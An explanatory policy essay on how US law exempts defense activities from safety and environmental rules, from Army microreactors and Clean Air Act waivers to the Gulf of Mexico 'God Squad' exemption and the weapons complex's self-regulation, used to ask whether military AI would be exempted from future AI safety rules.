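# National-security exemptions from safety and environmental law, and whether defense AI would be exempted too

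## What a national-security exemption is, and the question it raises for AI

A national-security exemption is any legal arrangement that frees a defense or security activity from a rule that binds comparable civilian activity. Governments have exempted weapons plants, military aircraft, warships and nuclear reactors from rules that protect workers, neighbors or the environment. They usually argue that national defense would suffer if the armed forces or their suppliers had to obey these rules. Armed forces also want to use artificial intelligence (AI), so legislators now writing safety rules for it must decide whether to exempt defense uses.

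The US Army's plan to put small nuclear reactors, or microreactors, on its bases shows how an exemption works. In August 2026 the Army chose five companies to build and run them on five bases. The awards are worth up to $2.2 billion and are expected to produce more than 20 reactors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026). A company that wants to run such a reactor for a factory or a town needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that regulates commercial nuclear power, but on an Army base the Army issues the license. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army official for installations and energy, told reporters that neither license automatically counts as the other, according to Breaking Defense's *5 key questions the Army is still working out* (2026). If Radiant Industries, whose reactor is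 going to Fort Benning in Georgia, later finds a civilian buyer for the same design, it will have to satisfy the NRC as well, even though the fuel and the hazard are the same.

This exemption is fairly narrow. Waksman said that the environmental rules for commercial reactors also apply on the bases, and the contracts require the companies to remove all radioactive material within two years after a reactor stops operating. The two licensing tracks may also become more closely connected. Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) describes an April 2026 NRC proposal for a quicker route to a civilian license for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already approved.

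### Four forms of exemption

The Army is free from NRC licensing through a *scope exclusion*, which means the law never covers the defense activity, so nobody has to request an exemption. *Defense Nuclear Reactors and Grid Sales* (Ponangi and Haemer, 2026) traces this exclusion to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which reserves military uses of atomic energy to the President and the armed forces and places their reactors outside civilian licensing. NRC rules extend the exclusion to Defense Department contractors (eCFR, *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*). A reactor needs no NRC license if the military department concerned determines that it serves a military purpose, even when the base sells surplus electricity to the public grid. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military systems from its scope.

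An armed service can decline to use an exclusion. The Air Force put a planned five-megawatt microreactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska through Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing. Ponangi and Haemer found no published reason for this, but infer that the Air Force was following the 2019 defense authorization act, in which Congress asked for a pilot project with a "licensed" reactor.

A *waiver* is relief from a rule that does apply. A named official grants it case by case, usually for a limited time. The Clean Air Act, for instance, lets the President exempt a federal source of air pollution for up to a year, and renew the exemption a year at a time, if he determines that this is in "the paramount interest of the United States." The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) lists similar clauses in the other main pollution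 laws.

Under *self-regulation*, the agency that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for making American nuclear weapons, regulates its own reactors this way. Many of its rules are internal orders, which it can change without public notice. Over the fall and winter of 2025–26, officials cut more than 750 pages from the orders that govern a program of experimental reactors, leaving about a third of the text. They shared the new version with the companies building the reactors but not with the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The department told NPR that the cuts removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardizing safety. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the department posted the orders about a month later.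 The department's regulatory power developed around research and weapons work, but it now covers these reactors, which are commercial designs meant for civilian customers. Several companies are building theirs outside the national laboratories.

*Protection from lawsuits* leaves the rule in force but takes away outsiders' means of enforcing it. Ohio spent years trying to make the Department of Energy clean up its uranium-processing plant at Fernald. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not consented to state fines for the department's past violations of the water and hazardous-waste laws.

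### Why a state cannot regulate a federal plant

Ohio lost because of sovereign immunity, the doctrine that a government cannot be sued, fined or regulated by a state unless that government's own legislature clearly consents. In the United States the doctrine rests on the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the courts have taken this to mean that no state may control federal operations. Otherwise a single state could halt a program that Congress enacted for the whole country.

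Before 1970, the Clean Air Act only asked federal agencies to cooperate in controlling pollution as far as practicable, and Congress came to see them as "notoriously laggard." The power plant that supplied the congressional offices polluted Washington's air, and the city could do almost nothing about it. In 1970 Congress therefore required federal facilities to meet state pollution requirements to the same extent as anyone else. Two years later, Kentucky asked facilities of the Army, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company) and the Atomic Energy Commission (which then ran the nuclear weapons plants) to apply for state operating permits, as private polluters had to. All of them refused, although they supplied or offered the data required on the application form.

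Kentucky sued and lost in every court. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that federal plants had to meet Kentucky's emission limits but held that they did not need the state's permits. A plant that needs a permit cannot operate without one, even if it meets the limits, so a state could shut it down by withholding the permit. The Court would accept that Congress had given states this power only if its consent was "clear and unambiguous," and it could not find that consent in the act. Kentucky objected that a duty is meaningless if the state cannot enforce it. The Court replied that this wrongly assumed only states could enforce the duty. On the same day, in *EPA v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), the Court applied the same test to water permits and reached the same result.

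Congress has since supplied the missing consent. In 1977 it amended the Clean Air Act to require federal facilities to follow procedural rules, including permit requirements. After the Ohio ruling, it also consented to fines under the hazardous-waste law, and the conference report, which the EPA reproduces, states that this consent covers punitive penalties. Courts still read every such consent narrowly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made workers' compensation easier for cleanup workers to obtain at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors and Congress had not clearly consented to that.

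By default, therefore, state rules do not apply to federal activity. A state that passed an AI safety law could not make the Army obtain a permit for its own AI systems unless Congress had plainly allowed it. A general law that binds every AI developer, including those who sell to the Army, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, since the doctrine does not bar all state regulation that affects federal work.

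### Compliance cost and capability penalty

Safety rules can cost an armed force money or reduce performance. A *compliance cost* is the money or time someone spends to meet a rule that leaves the product's performance unchanged. A *capability penalty* is a loss of performance caused by the rule or the safer design.

Radiation shielding can illustrate both a compliance cost and a capability penalty. One of the principles that the Department of Energy dropped from its reactor orders is "as low as reasonably achievable," under which an operator must keep radiation doses below the legal limit wherever it reasonably can. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told NPR that without the principle companies could build with less concrete shielding and give workers longer shifts, which would lower their costs. For a reactor that stays on one base, the extra concrete is a compliance cost, because it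 adds to the bill without changing the electricity output. If the Army wanted a reactor that it could fly to a remote outpost, the same rule would impose a capability penalty, because each ton of shielding would use up some of the aircraft's lift, and beyond a certain weight the aircraft could not carry the reactor.

A defense ministry can pay the cost of complying with a rule out of its budget, but it cannot always restore lost performance with money. Performance in war also matters relative to the enemy's, so the loss is more serious for a military than for most civilian firms. A rule that makes every airliner slightly heavier leaves competing airlines about where they were, while a rule that makes only one country's fighters heavier puts them at a disadvantage against its rival's. Congress seems to have had something like this in mind when it wrote the Noise Control Act. According to the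 Congressional Research Service, the President may not exempt ordinary federal equipment from certain noise standards, but may exempt aircraft and weapons or equipment "designed for combat use."

This argument has limits, because armed forces have their own reasons to want safe equipment. An unsafe aircraft kills trained crews, and an unreliable weapon fails when troops need it. A rule that prevents such failures may add to capability on balance. The hard cases are those where the danger falls mainly on people outside the armed forces, or where the danger is small and uncertain but following the rule reduces performance immediately.

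### How a safety rule could make an AI system less capable

Some rules for AI would impose only compliance costs. Keeping records, reporting accidents or publishing test results takes a developer's staff time but doesn't change how well its system works. Other rules would affect the system's performance.

A rule might limit autonomy, or how much a system may do without a person directing it. A drone pilot needs a steady radio link, which the enemy can jam. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in the war in Ukraine, drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control. A rule that required a pilot to steer the drone all the way to its target would give up most of that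 gain.

A rule might instead require a person to approve certain actions. How much that would limit the military depends on which actions need approval and when. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that drones with such software still need an operator for tasks like identifying a target. Requiring a human to choose the target would change little for those drones, because a human already does. The rule would be more limiting if approval had to come late in an attack, when the communications link may have failed. American planners assume that links will fail. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy for running AI models on warships and with Marine units that calls for systems that keep working when the enemy jams communications.

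A cap on training, by contrast, would limit what a model can do in every use, military or civilian. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on specialized computers, and more computing power has generally produced more capable models. A law could cap that computing power, or ban training beyond some level of ability until the developer has shown adequate safeguards. An armed force that bought a model trained under either rule would get the same weaker version as everyone else, while a rival outside the law's reach would not face that limit.

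Delaying an AI system for safety testing can make a military less capable. Three months of testing is a compliance burden for a product that changes once a decade, but when models improve within months, it can leave soldiers with an older system than the enemy's. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, reasons this way. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) gives its priority projects six months to put a first demonstration in front of users. It calls for the military to build on "its lead over our adversaries," as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment is the degree to which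 an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth was therefore openly accepting a safety risk because he considered delay worse.

### The question, and what to look for in each case

If a safety rule made AI systems less capable, would governments waive it for defense uses? No country has yet tested such a rule for long, so most of the evidence has to come from older technologies. Much of it concerns the cost of complying with rules on matters such as permits, waste handling and groundwater. That evidence can show how readily governments exempt their own defense activities, but it can't establish what they do when a rule would reduce performance. Cases in which a rule would have made an aircraft, ship or weapon work less well are rarer and deserve more weight. Cases in which a military could have had an exemption but did without one, as at Eielson, also deserve more weight, because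 a list of exemptions alone would make exemptions look inevitable.

Exemptions differ in who decides them. The military department that wants a reactor also determines that the reactor has a military purpose, whereas a Clean Air Act waiver requires the President. Whoever decides may also be able to broaden what counts as defense. President Trump's May 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), calls for an Army-regulated reactor by September 30, 2028, and instructs the Secretary of Energy to begin designating certain AI data centers as critical defense facilities. The designation concerns their electricity supply and doesn't exempt any AI system from safety rules, but it applies a defense label to privately built computing.

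How long an exemption lasts matters because when it expires, somebody has to decide again whether to grant it, and perhaps defend that decision. A one-year waiver requires this after a year, while a scope exclusion continues until the legislature changes the law.

How soon people object to a hazard depends partly on who it harms. A military service that accepts the risk of flying an unsafe aircraft loses its own crew and aircraft in a crash. But when a weapons plant contaminates a well, it harms families who had no part in the decision and may not learn of the contamination for decades. A military AI system could harm the soldiers who use it, civilians near the fighting or, if people lost control of a very capable system, the general public.

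The last question is what ended the exemption, if anything did. An accident, a lawsuit, a new statute, the end of a rivalry, or a safer design that performs just as well could end it, some much faster than others. Congress overturned the ruling on Kentucky's air permits within about a year, but by then Kentucky had been asking for the permits for five years.

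## The exemption clauses in US environmental law and how often they have been used

The President can waive most of the main American pollution laws for a particular federal facility, while under two wildlife laws the Secretary of Defense's judgment is decisive. The table lists the clauses that matter most to defense. RCRA, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, governs how businesses and agencies handle hazardous waste. The Superfund law governs the cleanup of places where such waste has escaped.

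| Clause | Who decides | Test | Longest term | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 118(b) (federal sources) | President | "Paramount interest of the United States" | 1 year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) (any source of hazardous air pollutants) | President | Technology to meet the standard is "not available," and exemption is in national security interests | 2 years, renewable | On each exemption |
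| Clean Water Act, section 313 | President | Paramount interest | 1 year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| RCRA, section 6001 | President | Paramount interest | 1 year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1447 | President | Paramount interest | 1 year, renewable | Every January, with reasons |
| Superfund law, section 120(j) (Energy and Defense Department sites) | President | Necessary to protect national security interests | 1 year, renewable | Within 30 days, with reasons |
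| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Secretary of Defense makes a finding, and a committee must then grant the exemption | Necessary for reasons of national security | No limit | None in the clause |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act, section 101(f) | Secretary of Defense, after conferring with the Commerce or Interior Secretary | Necessary for national defense | 2 years, renewable | Within 30 days, to the armed services committees |

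Congress did not define "paramount interest" or "national security" in any of these laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) points out that the official who grants an exemption also has discretion to decide whether an activity qualifies. Only section 112(i)(4) adds a factual test that outsiders could check, since engineers can say whether a filter or a leak detector is on the market.

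The President may not exempt a federal facility from the air, water, drinking-water or hazardous-waste laws for lack of money unless he has asked Congress for the money and Congress has failed to provide it, so the cost of compliance is a weak ground for an exemption. The Congressional Research Service also lists standards that the President cannot lift for federal facilities at all, including the air standards for newly built sources and the water standards for toxic pollutants.

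The exemptions for military equipment are more generous. Under both the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, the President may issue regulations exempting classes of weapons, aircraft and vehicles that are "uniquely military in nature," and must reconsider them only every three years. As in the Noise Control Act, Congress was more lenient where a rule was more likely to reduce military capability, although that reason doesn't appear in the texts.

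### Secrecy in place of a waiver

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has no national-security clause. It requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before undertaking a major project with significant effects, but doesn't stop the agency from going ahead afterwards. Courts have refused to read a general defense exemption into the act, though they have made allowances for defense in other ways.

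In 1971, for example, a federal appeals court held that NEPA applied to a planned underground nuclear test. The plaintiffs had a good legal case, and the judges had serious doubts about the government's impact statement. But the court, citing national security and foreign policy, declined to halt the test, and it went ahead.

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding whether an agency has complied with the law. In the late 1970s the Navy was building bunkers on Oahu, Hawaii, that could hold nuclear weapons, and local groups demanded an environmental impact statement on the risks. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons there, because that information was classified. An appeals court ordered it to write a "hypothetical" statement that assumed it would. The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). If the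 Navy did plan to store nuclear weapons in the bunkers, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required it to prepare a statement for its own use. But it did not have to publish the classified material, because NEPA's disclosure requirement follows the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. Because the Navy's plans were secret, neither the Court nor the public could determine whether it had complied with NEPA, and the Court called the matter "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case."

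### The few waivers before 2025

The best-known waiver under a pollution law also concerned secrecy. In 1994 former workers at the Air Force's secret test site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, and the widows of two colleagues filed two lawsuits, alleging that the site had burned hazardous waste in open pits and that the smoke had made workers ill. One asked the court to make the Air Force obey RCRA. The other, *Kasza v. Browner*, accused the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the site and publish the results, as RCRA requires for federal waste facilities.

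The EPA then inspected Groom Lake but kept its findings secret. In August 1995 the trial judge ruled that the government had to publish them or obtain a presidential exemption, and President Clinton signed one the next month. It exempted the site only from waste rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people, so the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully. Clinton and his successors renewed the exemption annually.

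The workers lost their case against the Air Force because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. The workers argued that Congress had displaced the privilege when it wrote a specific exemption clause into RCRA, with a one-year limit and a duty to report. In 1998 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument and dismissed the case because its subject was a state secret. The government could therefore have defeated the suit without any exemption. A tally of RCRA exemptions would count Groom Lake once, or once for each renewal, but would not include the use of the privilege that decided the case.

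Presidents have rarely used the other "paramount interest" clauses, and not always for defense. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from the air, water, noise and waste laws so the government could house Cuban and Haitian refugees there. President Reagan renewed the exemption the following year. In January 2008 President Bush used a similar clause in the Coastal Zone Management Act to exempt Navy sonar training. The Secretary of Defense had already exempted sonar training from the Marine Mammal Protection Act twice, for six months in 2006 and for two years in 2007.

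### What Congress granted and refused after 2002

The Defense Department told Congress that it seldom asked for waivers because it ran a vast number of exercises on hundreds of bases, and seeking an exemption for each would be onerous. Waivers that expired after a year or two also suited single events better than continuous training. The department therefore asked Congress to change six environmental laws in a package for the 2003 fiscal year called the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative. Readiness is the ability of armed forces to carry out their missions, including the training this requires.

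Congress agreed to change three of the laws, all of which protect wildlife. The first was the Migratory Bird Treaty Act. A federal court had ruled in 2002 that the armed forces needed permits for birds they killed unintentionally. Congress responded by suspending the act for readiness activities until the Interior Department wrote new regulations. The regulations, issued in 2007, allow such deaths if the military takes steps to reduce any significant harm to a bird species. If the military doesn't do so, the Interior Secretary can withdraw permission for the activity involved.

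The second change was narrower. Under the Endangered Species Act, the government designates "critical habitat," land that a species needs to survive, and restricts what federal agencies may do there. Congress let the Interior Secretary exclude military land if the base has a conservation plan that benefits the species. Officials had often accepted such plans before the change. The rest of the act, including the ban on killing protected animals, still applied on bases.

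Congress went furthest with the Marine Mammal Protection Act. It added the clause in the table, which lets the Secretary of Defense exempt his own department, and raised the amount of scientific evidence needed to show that a military activity harasses whales or dolphins.

The department kept asking for the other three changes through fiscal year 2008, but Congress never passed them. One would have given the armed forces three more years to meet air-quality requirements when they moved operations into areas with polluted air. The other two would have changed the hazardous-waste and Superfund laws so that shells and bombs lying on a working firing range no longer counted as waste or a release of pollution. Opponents warned that chemicals from the munitions could seep off the ranges and states would lose their authority to check for this. They also feared the changes would block citizen suits,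 in which private people sue violators to enforce an environmental law. Government auditors saw no sound case for the changes, and the department left them out of its request for 2009.

The three laws that Congress relaxed protect animals, while the three it left alone mainly protect people from dirty air and toxic chemicals. The Congressional Research Service reports that the refused exemptions met more opposition because of the risk to human health. This is modest evidence that legislators resist a defense exemption more firmly when it endangers their own constituents. However, refusing the munitions exemption had little effect on the military. Since 1997 an EPA regulation had treated fired munitions as waste only after somebody removed them from where they landed. The Defense Department wanted the same rule in the statute to protect it against lawsuits, and when Congress refused, the department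 kept training under the regulation.

### Air-pollution exemptions for private industry

In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider several recent limits on toxic air pollutants. It told companies that they could email a request for a presidential exemption in the meantime. President Trump began granting exemptions in April under section 112(i)(4), which no president had used in its 55 years. Unlike the clause for federal facilities, this section covers any source of hazardous air pollution, and most recipients were private companies.

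By the end of the year he had issued seven proclamations covering six industries, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing to overturn the proclamations. They exempted about a third of the country's coal-fired power plants, a quarter of its chemical manufacturers and nearly half of the plants that sterilize medical equipment with gas. They also covered one of the two main copper smelters and every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater Birmingham Alliance to Stop Pollution v. Trump* adds that all eleven American facilities with coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, received exemptions.

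*Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports, based on 3,000 pages of emails, that the White House approved more than 180 requests in this first round. One exemption went to a factory that does not appear to exist. An EPA spokesperson told ProPublica that the agency "played no role" in the decisions and only forwarded the emails to the White House. Trump exempted about 20 more petrochemical plants in July 2026. By October the total had reached 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation.

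Each exemption had to pass two tests. For the first, the proclamations state in nearly identical words that the technology to meet the limits "is not available" in a commercially viable form. The EPA had found otherwise when it wrote the limits. In one case it did so again under Trump, concluding in an October 2025 rulemaking that coke ovens would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges," according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026). About six weeks later, the President determined that the technology for them was not available.

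An NRDC lawyer in the cases wrote that article, but she points to other evidence that a court could check. Some of the exempted power plants and sterilizers had already reported emissions low enough to comply. Many of the rules for chemical plants and coke ovens require practices, such as regular leak checks, that need no new equipment. Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, also concluded that the equipment was readily accessible. A White House spokesperson defended the exemptions by saying the rules required "technologies that don't exist outside the imagination of Biden's EPA bureaucrats."

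The second test is whether an exemption serves national security. Steel, copper and chemicals go into weapons, and military hospitals need sterile instruments, but the proclamations contain only general statements of this kind, and Lipton and Joselow found little detail in the companies' claims. Nothing in these cases suggests that the air rules would have made any weapon perform worse. The companies wanted to avoid or postpone compliance costs, and the President used a national-security clause to let them.

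The EPA had estimated that the new rules would cut cancer risk in nearby communities by up to 96 percent for chemical plants and 92 percent for sterilizers. In April 2026, a faulty valve at an exempted sterilizer near Richmond, Virginia, released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. The plant's state permit allows 400 pounds a year. The suspended rule dealt with this kind of hazard, though it might not have prevented this leak.

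### The government's defense of the air exemptions

Environmental groups have brought five lawsuits against the exemptions, all in the federal district court in Washington. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues first that the court has no power to hear the challenge. The Clean Air Act specifies which decisions people may contest and where, and presidential exemptions are not among them. Congress instead required the President to report each exemption to it, which the government's lawyers take as a sign that Congress meant to review the exemptions itself. They also argue that a court cannot issue an injunction against the President for a discretionary act, and that the EPA has done nothing a court could order it to stop, since the exemptions take effect by themselves.

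The government argues that if the court does hear the case, it may ask only whether the President made the two determinations, and that the proclamations show he did. In the government's view, only he can decide whether the determinations are true, and the clause doesn't require him to name the missing technology or explain which limit it relates to. The government also argues that because the clause lets him exempt "any" source from "any" standard, he can exempt a whole industry at once.

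The lawyers also argue that the conflict with the EPA's findings can be explained by timing. When the EPA writes a limit, it predicts what plants will be able to achieve. The President decides later whether the technology is available, and by then the prediction may have proved wrong. The lawyers also read "not available" to include technology that a company cannot install before the deadline.

The distinction between a prediction and a later fact is reasonable, but it fits the coke oven case poorly, because the EPA made its finding only weeks before the President contradicted it. The argument about deadlines would also greatly weaken the technology test, since almost any company can say it needs more time. But if the government is right about the courts, neither weakness matters legally. The only remaining safeguard would be the report to Congress, which can't stop an exemption unless Congress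 passes a law, almost certainly over the President's veto.

The challengers reply that a limit has no effect if the President can satisfy it by reciting its words. They rely on an old line of cases in which judges struck down official acts that exceeded the powers granted by statute. Courts used this doctrine against several other Trump policies in 2025 and 2026, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. As of August 2026, no court had ruled in these lawsuits on whether the air exemptions were lawful.

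The coal plant case shows how a temporary exemption can outlast a challenge. Twelve groups sued in June 2025. In September Judge Paul Friedman put the case on hold because the EPA was already planning to repeal the rule the plants were exempt from. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, the groups objected that this would let the agency "perpetually dodge review," and twelve states supported them. The judge refused to reopen the case, and the exemption continued to protect the plants while the EPA worked on the repeal. In February 2026 the government told him that the EPA had taken its final action, and in March the court stayed the case.

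### The Gulf of Mexico oil and gas exemption

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult government biologists before authorizing an activity that could harm a protected species. Agencies may not authorize an activity that would probably jeopardize the species' survival. The act also affects offshore oil companies, because they need federal leases and permits. A committee of senior officials can exempt an activity that the act would otherwise prohibit. People call it the "God Squad" because it can let a species die out.

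An exemption under the Endangered Species Act normally requires an application, a study of alternatives and a finding that the action's benefits outweigh those of the alternatives. Under section 7(j), however, the Endangered Species Committee must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth was the first secretary to obtain one this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The committee had previously granted only two exemptions, in 1979 and 1992, neither for national security.

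On March 13, 2026, Hegseth sent his finding to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee. It covered all oil and gas exploration and production under the federal offshore program in the Gulf of Mexico. Hegseth argued that lawsuits about endangered species threatened to halt production there and discouraged companies from investing. He wrote that a halt would disrupt military operations and benefit Iran and Russia. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Says Iran, Russia Risks Justify Gulf Species Exemption* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's papers also cited the disruption of world oil supplies by the war in Iran.

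No halt in Gulf oil production had occurred, though a long one would have been serious because armed forces need fuel. In August 2024 a court in Maryland had struck down the biologists' earlier opinion, which set out the protective measures that companies had to follow, and the industry warned that operations could stop if the government didn't replace it in time. The National Marine Fisheries Service issued a new opinion in May 2025, before the old one lapsed. The companies were producing oil while following its measures, which include steps to keep ships from hitting Rice's whales. In its latest assessment the service put the number of those whales at 51.

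The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, tried to stop the committee from meeting. On March 27, Judge Rudolph Contreras refused to block the meeting because he was not convinced that he had jurisdiction (Magill 2026, *Court Allows Endangered Species ‘God Squad’ to Meet Tuesday*). The committee met on March 31, and its six members voted unanimously to grant the exemption.

The committee read section 7(j) as requiring it to grant the exemption once the secretary had made his finding. In its order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), it concluded that the usual application and weighing of alternatives then do not apply. It also concluded that it need not set new protective measures, although those already in the oil and gas program continue. The exemption has no expiry date. It covers existing leases and those the government issues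 through 2029, and work on one lease can last 40 years. The Congressional Research Service notes that the statute is unclear on whether the committee could skip the usual steps. It suggests that Congress might define "national security" for this purpose, since officials could use the same approach for other oil regions, water projects or fishing.

The Center for Biological Diversity challenged the exemption on the day of the vote. It argued that litigation "is not a rational basis for invoking the national security exemption," according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil* (2026). NRDC also sued. The committee maintains that only the two federal appeals courts covering the Gulf states may review its order.

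The latest ruling favored the government without deciding whether the exemption was valid. On June 25, 2026, a federal judge dismissed an older lawsuit over the 2025 biologists' opinion because the exemption had made the opinion's legal adequacy moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The dismissal ended part of the litigation that Hegseth had cited as a reason for the exemption. In July, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told its clients that challenges to the exemption itself were still pending, with no clear timetable.

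### When courts question a national-security finding

Judges do not always accept the government's national-security claims. When the Trump administration cited national security to halt the construction of offshore wind farms, federal courts were skeptical, and some judges suggested that the government was not making the claim in good faith, according to Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism*. In October 2026, another judge refused to let the administration dismiss a Clean Air Act lawsuit against the AI company SpaceXAI, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026).

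Two differences help explain why the wind companies fared better than the opponents of the air exemptions have so far. An agency's order to stop work is subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges ask for evidence and reasons but does not cover the President. The wind companies could also show their injury easily, because each day of delay cost them money. An exemption relieves a company of a burden and spreads the harm among neighbors, who must first prove they are entitled to sue. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that the groups challenging the chemical-plant exemptions have failed to prove this for 25 of the plants.

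A national-security finding that relieves a company of a safety rule is therefore harder to challenge than one that stops its business. If a future AI law let the President waive a rule for national security, requiring published reasons and expressly allowing lawsuits would give judges something to examine. They might have very little to examine if the waiver clause were modeled on section 112(i)(4) and the government's reading of that section prevails.

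### What a count of waivers can show

Before 2025, the US government rarely issued waivers from environmental law in the name of defense. But the number of waivers is a poor measure of how much activity they exempted. Clinton's waiver for Groom Lake lifted one kind of disclosure at one site, while the single Gulf order covers an offshore industry for decades.

Rare use can be a sign of restraint. A president must sign each waiver and report it to Congress, in most cases every year. Many agencies may also have found that they could comply at an acceptable cost. Rare use can also mean that officials didn't need a waiver because another form of exemption already protected them. The Navy used classification to avoid review of its bunkers in Hawaii, and the Air Force used the state secrets privilege to defeat the Groom Lake workers' lawsuit. The EPA's munitions regulation protected firing ranges.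 For many years states could not fine federal weapons plants, so the Energy Department had less reason to ask the President for relief from state waste rules.

Section 112(i)(4) allows a cleaner comparison because private chemical plants and coke ovens could not claim sovereign immunity or regulate themselves, and they had strong reasons to want relief. Presidents from Nixon to Biden still never used the clause, either because they held back or because they thought its technology test was hard to meet. In 2025 Trump used it seven times, although Congress had not loosened the test. The earlier restraint depended on how presidents chose to read their powers, so it is a poor guide to what a later president will do.

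Waivers also become common when one official can grant them at little political or legal risk. A 2005 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement in order to build border barriers, and it allows only constitutional challenges in court. Secretaries of both parties have used it repeatedly.

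## How the nuclear weapons complex regulated itself

The US nuclear weapons complex is the group of government-owned plants and laboratories, most run by contractors, that made nuclear weapons and their materials. Around 1990 it had about 17 sites in 13 states and more than 100,000 employees, according to the panel discussion *Regulation of Nuclear Materials* (Schroeder, McMillan and Reicher, 1992). Presidents had little need to waive safety laws for these plants, because for about forty years the agency that ran them also wrote most of their safety rules.

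### One agency for weapons, safety and secrecy

The Army built the first plants during the Second World War, under deadlines that Hess, in *Hanford*, calls "impossible." At the Hanford plutonium site in Washington State, welders and pipefitters had to make equipment work while engineers were still changing the designs, and almost nobody there knew what the site produced.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the nuclear weapons program to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on January 1, 1947. The commission owned the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, and it also wrote the safety rules for handling that material. It controlled "restricted data," a legal category that covers information about weapons design and the production of nuclear material from the moment someone creates it, without a separate decision to classify it.

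A plant manager who broke a safety rule answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, which also wanted his plant's output. A state health officer who suspected a leak had no right to enter the plant or see its measurements. No private company could make nuclear weapons, so there was no competitor whose safety record could be compared with the commission's. A defense ministry that built AI systems, set its own safety tests and classified the results would be in much the same position as the commission.

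In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act to let private companies own reactors. Because of the hazards, the companies had to get a license from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the commission's own weapons plants did not need one. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation* cites two sections that exclude defense production from licensing and others that let the department "set radiation protection standards for itself and its contractors." The act also made "the maximum contribution to the common defense and security" its paramount objective, so an official who put production ahead of caution could cite the act as justification.

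By the early 1970s critics were arguing that the commission could not both promote nuclear power and police it. Congress agreed and abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 the NRC licensed civilian reactors, while a second new agency took over nuclear research and the weapons plants. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC could regulate a few of the department's facilities, such as long-term stores for high-level waste, but none that made weapons. The weapons program therefore kept the conflict of interest that Congress had removed from civilian nuclear power.

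### Who protected the workers

In 1970 Congress passed a general workplace safety law and created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enforce it. The law bars OSHA from regulating working conditions that another federal agency already regulates under its own statute. The Atomic Energy Commission had such a statute, so it remained responsible for the safety of contractors' employees at the weapons plants, and the Energy Department later took over that role. The same agency therefore ordered the plutonium parts and oversaw the safety of the machinists who made them.

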